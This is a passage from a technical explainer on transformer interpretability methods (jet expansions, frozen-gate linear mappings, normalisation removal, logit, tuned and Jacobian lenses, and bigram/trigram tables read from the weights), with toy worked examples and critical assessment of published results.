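2. Replace each copy with its jet at x_i. By Taylor's theorem, this introduces an error of order w_i‖y − x_i‖^(k+1).
3. Set y equal to the sum x̄.
4. Bound all the errors by r^(k+1).

In step 4, an error of order w × distance^(k+1) becomes one of order (w × distance)^(k+1), which is smaller by a factor of w^k. The lemma still holds for fixed weights, because the constant in the O notation can absorb this factor, but the constant grows as the weights shrink. With 32 equally weighted centres, it is unchanged at order 0, but 32 times larger at order 1, 1,024 times at order 2 and 32,768 times at order 3.

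For example, if we split an input of 1 to the squaring block into ten parts of 0.1 and expand to first order with equal weights, each jet is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19, and so is their average. The true value is 1, so the error is 0.81. Here r is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and r² is 0.0081, which is 100 times smaller than the error. One factor of ten comes from the weights and the other from adding up ten errors. Cutting the stream into more parts makes r look better but increases the error. With 100 parts of 0.01, r falls to about 0.01 while the error rises to 0.98.

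### Two blocks and four paths

Although the lemma guarantees little for real inputs, one can still use the weighted jets to define paths. Take a network with two blocks, γ₁ and γ₂, and an output step Dec that normalises the stream and applies the unembedding. Write x_∅ for the embedding and x_{1} for block 1's output. The network computes

f = Dec(x_∅ + x_{1} + γ₂(x_∅ + x_{1})).

The sum inside γ₂ is the first obstacle. Expanding γ₂ with x_∅ and x_{1} as centres replaces its output with two terms, x_{2} = w₁J^kγ₂(x_∅) and x_{1,2} = w₂J^kγ₂(x_{1}). The stream now has four parts, but Dec is also nonlinear, so one expands it too, with all four parts as centres and a new set of weights ω₁ to ω₄:

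| Path | Term |
|---|---|
| Direct | ω₁ J^kDec(x_∅) |
| Through block 1 only | ω₂ J^kDec(x_{1}) |
| Through block 2 only | ω₃ J^kDec(x_{2}) |
| Through both blocks | ω₄ J^kDec(x_{1,2}) |

These correspond to the four paths of the linear network and, at order 0, are also easy to compute. For the path through block 2 only, we feed the embedding straight into block 2, multiply by w₁, normalise, unembed and multiply by ω₃. Normalisation discards a vector's length, so w₁ cancels out and only the outer weight, ω₃, affects the result.

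At order 1 or higher, the path labels are less accurate. The jet at x_∅ includes a derivative multiplied by the distance to the variate, and that distance is block 1's output. A path labeled as skipping block 1 therefore still depends on it. In the squaring example, the first-order estimate of 2 at the embedding was the sum of 1 from the embedding itself and 1 from the derivative times 0.5. Only order-0 paths don't depend on the rest of the stream, which makes them the natural choice for a table that should cover every token regardless of context.

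### The algorithm

For deeper networks, Chen and colleagues turn these steps into a procedure, jet_expand. It takes a network, a block number ℓ, a set of centres and an order k, and does the following:

1. For each centre, form the weighted jet of what the block computes, w_i J^kγ_ℓ(x_i).
2. For each centre, form the weighted jet of the skip connection, w_i J^kid(x_i), where id is the function that returns its input unchanged.
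3. Subtract all these terms from the network's actual state after the block. The difference is the remainder, δ.

The output step has no skip connection, so the procedure expands Dec alone. The terms from one call can serve as centres in the next, which extends paths through the network.

Because a skip connection is already linear, step 2 does no harm at order 1 and above, where the weighted jets add up to the incoming stream. At order 0, the weighted jets are just w_i x_i. With two equal weights, parts of 1 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.25, and the other half of the stream moves into the remainder.

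Applying the procedure at every block gives the maximal expansion of 2^L paths, all with equal weights. One can also expand only a few blocks and leave the others in the remainder. Chen and colleagues recover several older techniques this way. For example, Veit and colleagues deleted a block from an image network, which is an order-0 expansion of the next block with the state from before the deleted block as its only centre.

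### An exact rewriting

However poor the estimates are, the final result is an equation:

network output = sum of the chosen paths + δ.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that their expansions may be inaccurate by describing the method as an algebraic rewriting meant to aid interpretation. They do not promise that the remainder is small. They compare the method to a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. A few of those frequencies can help diagnose a faulty circuit even if they do not reproduce the whole signal.

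The reply is correct, but this kind of exactness is trivial. Because δ is defined as whatever is missing, the equation would hold for any terms, even random ones, just as 7 = 100 − 93. For the same reason, the gap in the lemma's proof does not affect the equation. The comparison with Fourier analysis is also too generous, because a signal has only one set of Fourier coefficients, while the terms of a jet expansion change with the centres, order and weights, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The case for a particular path has to rest on what it computes and the measured size of what it leaves out.

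They expect a small remainder when someone expands the model's behaviour on a particular sentence, but not for their bigram tables. They say the remainder's size depends on the type of expansion, the nonlinearity, and the distance between centre and variate. For individual sentences, they measured it with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of logits and ignores their magnitudes.

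### Choosing the order and the weights

It is tempting to reduce the remainder by raising the order. Chen and colleagues warn that this does not generally work, and the toy transformer from the first section shows why. Its final stream (7, 1) was the sum of the embedding (4, 0), the attention output (1, 1) and the MLP output (2, 0). Expanding the output step with these three parts as centres gives the following logits:

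| | "least" | "once" | "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Order 0, equal weights | 2.89 | 2.28 | 1.67 |
| Order 1, equal weights | 4.24 | 1.34 | −1.57 |
| Order 0, best weights | 2.86 | 1.95 | 1.03 |

The first-order expansion is much worse, mostly because of the attention output. That vector has a length of only 1.4 but is a distance of 6 from the full stream. Its first-order estimate of the normalised stream is (4, −2), while the true vector is (1.4, 0.2).

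Raising the order further would not fix this. The Taylor series of the normalisation step converges only if the centre is closer to the full stream than to zero, which means the centre must supply more than half of the stream, measured along the stream's own direction. In the toy network the shares are 56 per cent for the embedding, 28 for the MLP output and 16 for the attention output, so only the embedding qualifies. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so at most one part can supply more than half. With several centres, at least one estimate will therefore normally get worse without limit as the order rises, unless the parts all point the same way.

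Better weights help more in this example. One can set every weight to 1/N or choose the weights that minimise the squared difference between the expansion's logits and the network's. Because the unembedding is linear, the optimisation can use hidden vectors with a few thousand entries instead of 50,000 logits. In the toy network, the best order-0 weights are 0.21 for the attention output and 0.79 for the other two parts together.

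The split of the 0.79 between the embedding (4, 0) and the MLP output (2, 0) is arbitrary, because the two point in the same direction and normalise to the same vector. The logits are identical whether the MLP gets all of it or none. Chen and colleagues restrict the weights to non-negative numbers summing to 1 partly because this makes them easier to interpret, and they note that a strictly convex error has a unique minimum. The error here is not strictly convex, and an optimised weight would be a poor measure of how much a block matters. Exactly parallel parts are unlikely in a real model, but nearly parallel ones would also make the weights unstable.

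Chen and colleagues used order 0 and equal weights for n-gram tables. For individual sentences, they tried several orders and optimised the weights by gradient descent.

### What an expansion costs

Writing down the paths takes almost no time. Evaluating them on an input takes time on the order of |C|(F + kB), where |C| is the number of centres, k is the order of the expansion, F is the time for a forward pass and B is the time for a backward pass, which computes derivatives. A first-order expansion with 32 centres needs up to about 32 forward and 32 backward passes, though storing shared results can reduce this. A zeroth-order expansion needs no backward passes. The maximal expansion has billions of paths and remains infeasible for large models.

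Building the full arrays of derivatives would make higher orders impractical. For a vector of 4,096 entries, the array of second derivatives has 4,096³ entries, or about 69 billion. But computing a jet requires only the derivatives along the line from the centre to the variate. JAX, a library for numerical computing, has an experimental module that computes these Taylor coefficients directly, by passing a truncated polynomial through the function instead of a single value.

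### Freezing the nonlinearities for one input

The remainder disappears if the expansion only has to describe one text at a time. Elhage and colleagues did this for attention by holding the attention weights fixed. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extends the idea to every nonlinear step in several modern language models.

The method works because each nonlinear step has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) depends on the input x. In normalisation, A(x) is one over the divisor, and in attention it is the attention proportions. In the activation function Swish, it is the sigmoid of x, which lies between 0 and 1. Golden runs the model on a text, records every A(x), and treats the recorded values as constants. This makes the computation linear, with one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's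 final output vector.

For a Swish neuron with an input of 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If the input is the sum of 3 and −1, the frozen gate splits the output into 2.64 and −0.88, which add up to 1.76. Freezing the gate differs from taking the derivative, which is 1.09 at this input and gives 2.18 when multiplied by it. In Golden's tests, the ordinary matrix of derivatives also failed to reproduce the model's output, while the frozen version had a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. The tests covered models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

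The method needs linear layers without added constants, which many open models have. It also takes fairly little compute for short texts. For Llama 3.2 3B, computing all the matrices for eight tokens takes about ten seconds on one graphics processor. Each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns.

The accuracy holds only for the text that supplied the frozen values. If the Swish neuron's input falls from 2 to 1, the frozen gate gives 0.88, but the true output is 0.73. Golden points out that the matrices fail even very close to the original input. The matrices cannot fill an n-gram table, because each context would need a new set. They also leave out how the model computed its gates and attention proportions, which is often the interesting part.

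An exact split also does not show what would happen if one of the parts were removed. With the toy network's divisor frozen at 5, the attention output adds (0.2, 0.2) to the normalised stream and 0.6 to the logit of "least". But removing the attention output from the final stream also lowers the divisor to 4.24, so the logit drops by only 0.17.

Jets and frozen gates can also split the same output differently, even when both splits are exact. For the ReLU neuron with parts 3 and −1, freezing gives contributions of 3 and −1, while first-order jets with weights (1, 0) give 2 and 0. Both pairs add up to the neuron's output of 2. Freezing at least shows what each part put into the neuron, while the jets assign the whole output to the part whose estimate happened to be right.

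### Making normalisation linear

One can also change the model itself. Baroni and colleagues replaced every layer normalisation in the GPT-2 models with a version that still subtracts the mean but divides by a fixed number, the average divisor at the time of the replacement. The new version is linear, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

Replacing all the normalisations at once ruins the model. Baroni and colleagues instead replaced them one by one and trained the model further after each replacement. They started with the normalisations that feed the MLPs, then replaced those for attention, and finally the one before the unembedding. They also added a training penalty that pushed the vectors at different positions towards similar sizes.

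Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the normalisations together. They mix the normal step with a fixed scaling and gradually lower the share of the normal step from 1 to 0. The losses on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, are similar for both methods:

| Model | Fine-tuned with normalisation | Removed one by one (Baroni and colleagues) | Faded out together (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
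|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

The rise of 0.025 for GPT-2 XL with one-by-one removal means the model gives the correct next token about 2.5 per cent less probability on average. Longer training did not close the gap. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a rise of only 0.0087 for a model of about GPT-2's size, but that model had an unusual attention function and a piecewise linear activation function.

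The averages can hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median hardly changed (1.09 compared with 1.01), so a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident caused almost all of the increase. The gradual method gave a mean loss of 2.65.

The last normalisation is the hardest to remove. Kanavalau and colleagues show that with it in place, lengthening the final vector does not change the logits. Without it, a longer vector means larger logits, so the model can lower its training loss on tokens it already predicts correctly just by becoming more confident, and vector lengths keep growing. The researchers prevent this by penalising deviation from a fixed target length. The models they trained from scratch had at most 30 million parameters, so it is unclear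 how well the method would work for large modern models.

With a fixed divisor, the output step of a path expansion no longer needs jets. If the divisor were always 5, the toy network's direct path from "at" to "least" would contribute 1.6 in every text. Baroni and colleagues used a saved divisor to estimate each attention head's effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small, and compared this with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream. The estimates were off by 49 per cent of the average effect in the original model and by 0 per cent after layer normalization was removed.

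However, a table read from the altered model may not accurately describe the original. Baroni and colleagues found that the two models had similar internals but differed in systematic ways. In the altered model, the first token's vector no longer grew to several times the length of the others. Three neurons that had regulated the confidence of GPT-2 Medium stopped having any effect, and the model became more confident overall.

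Removing normalisation also does little to improve the accuracy of Taylor expansions deeper in the network. Baroni and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which uses a first-order Taylor expansion to predict how the output would change if an internal vector from the model's run on one text were copied into its run on another. Researchers had blamed layer normalisation for much of the method's inaccuracy. On 480 prompts, the predictions were no better without normalisation, which suggests that the errors come from the remaining nonlinearities, in the MLPs and the attention softmax.

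## Reading intermediate states as words

The residual stream has the same number of entries after every block, so researchers can apply the output step to an intermediate state as well as the final one. The resulting lists of scored words are called lens readouts, and lenses differ in what they do to the state before turning it into words.

### The logit lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, does nothing to the state beforehand. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in a post about GPT models. For the state h_ℓ after block ℓ, it computes

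LogitLens_ℓ = Dec(h_ℓ) = U ν(h_ℓ),

where ν is the final normalisation and U is the unembedding. In the toy network from the first section, on the text "pay at", it gives these logits:

| Stream at "at" | "least" | "once" | "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, (4, 0) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 |
| After attention, (5, 1) | 3.05 | 2.22 | 1.39 |
| After the MLP, (7, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each row shows what the network would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing. The first row is the direct path, and the last is the network's actual output.

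In some models, the rows show a prediction forming over successive blocks. Chen and colleagues applied the lens to GPT-2 Large on the phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". After "neural", the top word is "neural" itself for the first four blocks, "networks" for the next three, and "neural" again for two more. It becomes "network" at block 10, later changes to "system" for five blocks, and then returns to "network" for the rest of the model.

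Chen and colleagues show that the logit lens is a jet of order 0, which keeps only the function's value at the centre. If the output step has h_ℓ as its only centre and the final state h_L as its variate, then

J⁰Dec(h_ℓ)(h_L) = Dec(h_ℓ).

The variate has no effect on the right-hand side, so the logit lens depends only on the state it is applied to.

### Jet lenses

This suggests two generalisations, which Chen and colleagues call jet lenses. The iterative jet lens, which is meant to show how the prediction develops, keeps h_ℓ as the only centre and raises the order to 1 or more. The joint jet lens uses the separate outputs of all the blocks as centres, with jet weights. It gives one row of words per block and is meant to show what each block contributes.

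They tested both on GPT-Neo-2.7B, counting each of its 32 layers as one block. Earlier work had found that simple versions of the logit lens fail on this model family. On the same eight-token phrase, the logit lens's top word is "Supporters" at every position for the first 20 blocks, and "Supporters" remains the most common readout for several more. The model's real predictions, such as "network" after "neural", mostly appear only in the last two blocks.

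The first-order iterative lens looks far better. At block 1, its top words already match the model's final predictions at five of the eight positions ("network", "for", "which", "former" and a comma). The readout then barely changes until near the last block. The second-order lens matches six of the eight at block 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher orders give more meaningful readouts because they trace the indirect effects of early layers on the final logits.

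A jet of order 1 or more also depends on its variate, which here is the final state, and that state contains the answer. The jet's output at block 1 is therefore not enough to show that GPT-Neo's answer is mostly determined by then and that the logit lens fails to detect it.

### Where the first-order words come from

The effect is easy to calculate for plain normalisation, ν(h) = h/|h|, which scales every vector to length 1. Let u be the unit vector along h_ℓ.

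1. The value at the centre is ν(h_ℓ) = u.
2. A small step along u changes only the length of h_ℓ, which normalisation discards. A small step v at right angles to u changes the normalised vector by v/|h_ℓ|. The derivative therefore keeps only the part of a step at right angles to u, and divides it by |h_ℓ|.
3. The step from centre to variate is h_L − h_ℓ. Since h_ℓ has no part at right angles to itself, the part that remains is h_L^⊥, the part of the final state at right angles to h_ℓ.

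The first-order readout is therefore

J¹ν(h_ℓ)(h_L) = u + h_L^⊥ / |h_ℓ|,

followed by the unembedding. The first term is the logit lens. The second is the part of the final state that does *not* lie along the mid-network state, and it is larger when the mid-network state is short. Streams usually get longer with depth, so the second term tends to dominate in the early blocks.

The first-order lens can also give the right answer from a state that the network never computed. Suppose the toy network's final state is (7, 1) and the centre is the made-up vector (0, 1). With plain normalisation, the logit lens gives "least", "once" and "home" logits of 1, 3 and 5, so the top word is "home". For the first-order lens, u is (0, 1), the part of the final state at right angles to it is (7, 0), and the length of the centre is 1. The readout is (7, 1), with logits of 15, 10 and 5. These are proportional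 to the network's own logits of 3, 2 and 1, although the centre contained no information about the text.

The numbers here happen to give an exact match, but large models give an approximate one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the final state. If the vector is also short, the readout is close to a scaled-up copy of the final state, so its top word is the model's answer.

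The formula may also explain where the first-order lens fails on GPT-Neo. At the first token, "new", it gives the same top word as the logit lens from block 2 to the end, and for most of the depth that word is "Supporters". The formula predicts this if the state at that token is very long, because dividing by its length makes the second term negligible. Baroni and colleagues found such a long first-token vector in GPT-2 Medium, but a measurement would be needed to confirm that GPT-Neo has one. GPT-Neo's normalisation also subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale and offset, but these steps do not remove the dependence on the final state.

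The explanation in terms of indirect effects also fails. The lens differentiates only the output step, not the later blocks. Its readout includes whatever those blocks wrote into the final state, whether or not h_ℓ caused it. For the same reason, the first-order lens's closer overall agreement with the model's logits is not independent evidence that it reads the state correctly.

The joint lens has the same problem in every row. After "neural", "network" is the top word for none of GPT-Neo's 32 blocks at order 0 and for 31 of them at order 1. Every order-1 row includes most of the same final state, so this count does not show that 31 blocks each promote "network". At order 0, the final state affects only the optimised weights, so the words come from the blocks' own outputs, but most are unreadable fragments such as "airst" and "imbabwe".

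### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an older attempt to repair the logit lens that also uses information about the output, but obtains it through training. For each layer, it learns a linear map and a constant offset that make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In use, the lens receives only the intermediate state, so it cannot copy the final state as a first-order jet does, but it can learn to predict the output from early signs in that state.

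Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings. In the first third of the network, the learned linear map barely changed the intermediate states, and almost all of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens came from an offset that is the same for every text.

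### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates what the later blocks generally do with a state. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it records how a small change in the stream at one layer and position changes the final stream at the same position or a later one. The method averages these matrices over texts and positions:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

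The average covers 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, and there is one matrix per layer. Applying the lens means multiplying the state by this matrix before the usual output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U ν(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Suppose a mid-network state is (1, 2) and later blocks, on average, add 3 to the first entry for every 1 in the second. J_ℓ then turns (1, 2) into (7, 2). With the toy output vectors, and ignoring normalisation because it does not change the ranking, the logit lens gives "least", "once" and "home" scores of 4, 7 and 10. The J-lens gives them 16, 13 and 10, so the top word changes from "home" to "least".

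Unlike the first-order jet lens, the J-lens differentiates the later blocks and does not use the final state of the text it is applied to. Once the matrix is fixed, only h_ℓ determines which words rank highest. The average includes effects on later positions, so the list contains words that the state tends to make the model output at some point, which may not be good candidates for the next token.

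On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes a test of one similar spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model that is open, so anyone can repeat the test. "Spiders" was the J-lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

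The method also gives each vocabulary token a direction in the stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this direction as v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t, where u_t is the token's output vector after absorbing the learned scale of the final normalisation. The token's score is the dot product of v_t with the state, divided by a number that is the same for all tokens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the token directions to vectors other than states, labelling directions in a model with the words that score highest and lowest.

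### Testing the lens without rewarding a copy of the output

The J-lens predicts the model's next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, and the tuned lens predicts it best. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage of their method. The GPT-Neo example partly supports them, because it shows that a lens can match the output very well while revealing almost nothing about the state.

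Gurnee and colleagues instead used six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known word that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often each lens ranked that word near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, even when they averaged over only ten texts. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. In later layers the logit lens recovers much of the same content as the J-lens, and they still recommend it.

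Finding "spider" in a state does not prove that the model uses it, so they also change the states. To swap two words, they measure how much of each word's direction the state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. For example, a state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes a state with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". They make the change at every token position across a range of layers, then let the model continue.

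Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction inside Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly.

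They also tested whether the same direction is used for several kinds of question. For example, swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such question types, 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, and 101 did at double strength. Country swaps worked most reliably, while number-word swaps worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers differently, or its directions for them do not line up with the number tokens.

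### How much of the state the words cover

A state usually contains about 25 J-lens directions at above-chance levels. Together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the stream's variance than the same number of random directions would. The word list therefore leaves out most of the state.

The small share can still matter a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, which explained about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the parts on 90 two-step questions gave these results:

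| What they swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions of the two words | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the concept vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens directions held at their original levels | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-lens directions. So variance is a poor guide to importance in these tasks.

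Other tasks hardly depend on those directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name for another in the model's intermediate states. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was in the readout for both tasks, so a word can be clearly readable in a state without affecting what the model does next.

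Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position produced a similar division. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. The procedure did not remove directions for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so the drop in accuracy did not come simply from deleting the answer.

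### Weak points of the Jacobian lens

The lens makes two large simplifications. First, a derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies the whole state by J_ℓ, as though the state were a small step away from zero. Any large component that all states share will therefore rank the same words higher in every text. Subtracting the average state first would remove this effect. Second, J_ℓ is averaged over contexts, which can hide strong effects. If a direction raises a word's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and does not appear in the lens's output.

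The vocabulary limits what a readout can express. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions to a model in text it reads) appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. *J-Space* adds that word fragments, near-synonyms and translations fill much of the lists. Even a clear list does not show how its words are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to several. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some readouts. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and the researchers do not know whether these early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

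The tests favour cases that suit the method, since every prompt in the comparison of lenses had a known, single-word intermediate. Some of the swaps' success also follows from how the directions are defined, which is by their average effect on the model's output. Changing the sport in the model's answer by swapping "soccer" for "rugby" is therefore weak evidence. The change from 8 to 6 legs is much stronger evidence, because the definition of the "ant" direction does not include how many legs an ant has.

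## Extracting two- and three-token tables from the weights

A lens readout describes one position in one text. Chen and colleagues build tables that cover the whole vocabulary by choosing a path whose output depends on only one or two tokens and running every token, or every pair, through it. They call these tables jet bigrams and jet trigrams. The tables use order-0 jets, so each block runs on the input it receives along the path.

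### Bigrams

Attention is the only place where other tokens can affect a prediction, so a bigram path must skip every attention block. Chen and colleagues use the direct path and the paths through a single MLP. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, and treat it as a batch of one-token inputs.
2. For the direct path, leave the rows as they are. For a path through one MLP, feed every row straight into that MLP, skipping all earlier blocks, and keep only the MLP's output.
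3. Normalise each resulting vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix. The entry in row x and column i is e(x)[i], the logit that path e gives to token i after token x.
4. Sort the entries, or apply softmax to each row to get probabilities.

A model with 32 MLPs has 33 such paths. Their tables can stay separate, which is how one studies a single MLP, or one can average them into a single score:

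s(x)[i] = (1/|ξ|) Σ_{e∈ξ} e(x)[i],

where ξ is the set of chosen paths and |ξ| is their number. For trigrams the formula is the same, but x is a pair of tokens.

The average does not reflect how much each MLP normally contributes, because step 3 rescales every path's vector to the same length. An MLP that writes a vector of length 0.1 therefore influences the score as much as one that writes a vector of length 100.

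### Trigrams

A trigram path goes through one attention head and skips everything else. To score how strongly the tokens A and B together predict C:

1. Take the embeddings of A and B.
2. Feed the pair into the attention block as if it were the whole text, and isolate what the chosen head moves from A to B's position.
3. Normalise the result and multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every possible C.
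4. Repeat for all pairs.

How the model encodes position determines whether the resulting table describes adjacent tokens or a skip-trigram. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues leave out position embeddings for simplicity, so the tables don't show how far apart A and B are.

In step 2, B can drop out of the calculation. The head multiplies the vector from A by the proportion of B's attention that goes to A, but normalisation then removes this multiplier. In the toy network from the first section, "pay" supplies the vector (2, 0). The head writes (1.5, 0) when the attention proportion is 0.75 and (0.2, 0) when it is 0.1, but both normalise to (1.41, 0) and give the same logits. To keep B's effect, one must either multiply the logits by the attention proportion or also include what the head moves from B itself. Including it changes the head's output for "pay at" to (1, 1) and the top word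 from "least" to "home".

### How large the tables are

Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32 MLPs and 1,024 attention heads. At four bytes per entry, its tables would have these sizes:

| | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One bigram table | 32,000² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁹ | 4.1 GB |
| Bigram tables for all 33 paths | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 135 GB |
| One trigram table | 32,000³ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ | 131 TB |
| Trigram tables for all heads | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 134,000 TB |

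The calculation grows in the same way. Most of the operations are in the final multiplication, which uses vectors of 4,096 entries. At 10¹² operations per second, one bigram table takes about 8 seconds and one trigram table takes three days. All the heads together would take almost nine years.

Chen and colleagues used servers with 128 CPUs and one terabyte of memory, which is enough for every bigram table but not for a single full trigram table. Storing every entry is unnecessary, because one can compute a table a few rows at a time and keep only the highest scores. They kept the top 1,000 bigrams when they compared models. Keeping the ten best continuations of every token would leave 320,000 bigrams. Keeping ten for every pair of tokens would leave about ten billion trigrams, so one also has to restrict the first token or sample the pairs. Each further token multiplies the size of the table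 by 32,000, which is why the work stops at three.

The top of the list is mostly readable. A sample of every fiftieth entry among Llama-2-7B's top 1,000 bigrams includes "more than", "book" followed by "mark", and "system" followed by "atically", but also "from" followed by a Chinese character. Many of the pairs are pieces of a single word, so the table partly records how the tokeniser splits words.

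### Roles of single MLPs

Each path has its own table, so one can look for a common pattern in the top entries and treat it as the role of the MLP on that path. Chen and colleagues then tested these roles by removing the MLP from the full model and measuring how much the logit of the expected token changed.

| Model | MLP | Token it promotes | Change in logit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1 | "-ly" | −4.19 |
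| OLMo-7B | 1 | "else" | −3.35 |
| OLMo-7B | 3 | "-ing" | −0.58 |
| OLMo-7B | 9 | "-'t" | −9.73 |
| OLMo-7B | 17 | "than" | −4.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 19 | "-s" | −7.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | "-ing" | −14.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | "-es" | −3.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | "-ing" | −9.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | "-ity" | −11.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | "-ly" | −9.14 |

Roles and MLPs do not match one to one. In Llama-2-7B, two MLPs promote "-ing", and one of them also promotes "-ity".

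Most of these changes are very large. A drop of 14.61 would divide the token's odds by about two million if all other logits stayed the same, but they change too, because removing an MLP changes the input to every later block. The drop for "-ing" could mean that the model has lost a rule about suffixes or that it has generally stopped working properly. Telling these apart would require measuring the change for unrelated tokens and the effect of removing other MLPs. Chen and colleagues report only the change for the expected token, and they call the experiments preliminary.

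### Roles of single heads

For attention heads, they looked at the first block of OLMo-7B:

| Head | Change in logit after removal | Example of what it promotes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.157 | "s" after "Lemma let" | Mathematical text and LaTeX |
| 26 | −0.0093 | "-" after "20" and "23" | Dates |
| 16 | −0.0019 | "purposes" after "for use" | "for … purposes" |
| 30 | −0.0001 | "possible" after "into account" | "into account" and "into consideration" |

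(The paper's text numbers the heads one lower than its table does.) To test head 2, for example, they ran the model on "Lemma let" with and without the head and compared the logits for "s".

All four changes are negative, as expected, but they are small. If the other logits stay the same, the largest reduces the token's odds by about 15 per cent and the smallest by a hundredth of a per cent. The signs are also weak evidence, since four changes with random signs would all be negative one time in sixteen.

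Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is overdetermination, where several components can each produce the same effect, so the others make up for the loss of one. The other is that their trigram paths exclude MLPs, so they cover only part of what a head does. This second explanation could account for a table that misrepresents a head's role, but not for a small ablation effect, because removing a head from the full model also removes whatever it does through later MLPs.

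Overdetermination is more plausible, but it doesn't explain why MLPs differ from heads. Two MLPs in Llama-2-7B promote "-ing", yet removing either one lowers the logit by more than 9. Size may explain part of the difference, since an MLP in models like these has about 135 million weights and a head about 2 million.

### Inputs that the MLPs never receive

The main weakness of the MLP tables is that step 2 of the bigram procedure feeds a raw embedding to an MLP that normally receives the embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have added. This affects even the first MLP in OLMo and Llama, because the attention block before it adds to the embedding even when the text has only one token.

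An MLP is nonlinear, so different inputs can activate different neurons. Suppose the toy network's MLP has two ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 has input weights (0, 7.2) and output vector (1, 0). Neuron 2 has input weights (1, −6) and output vector (0, 1).

| Stream that the MLP reads | After normalisation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
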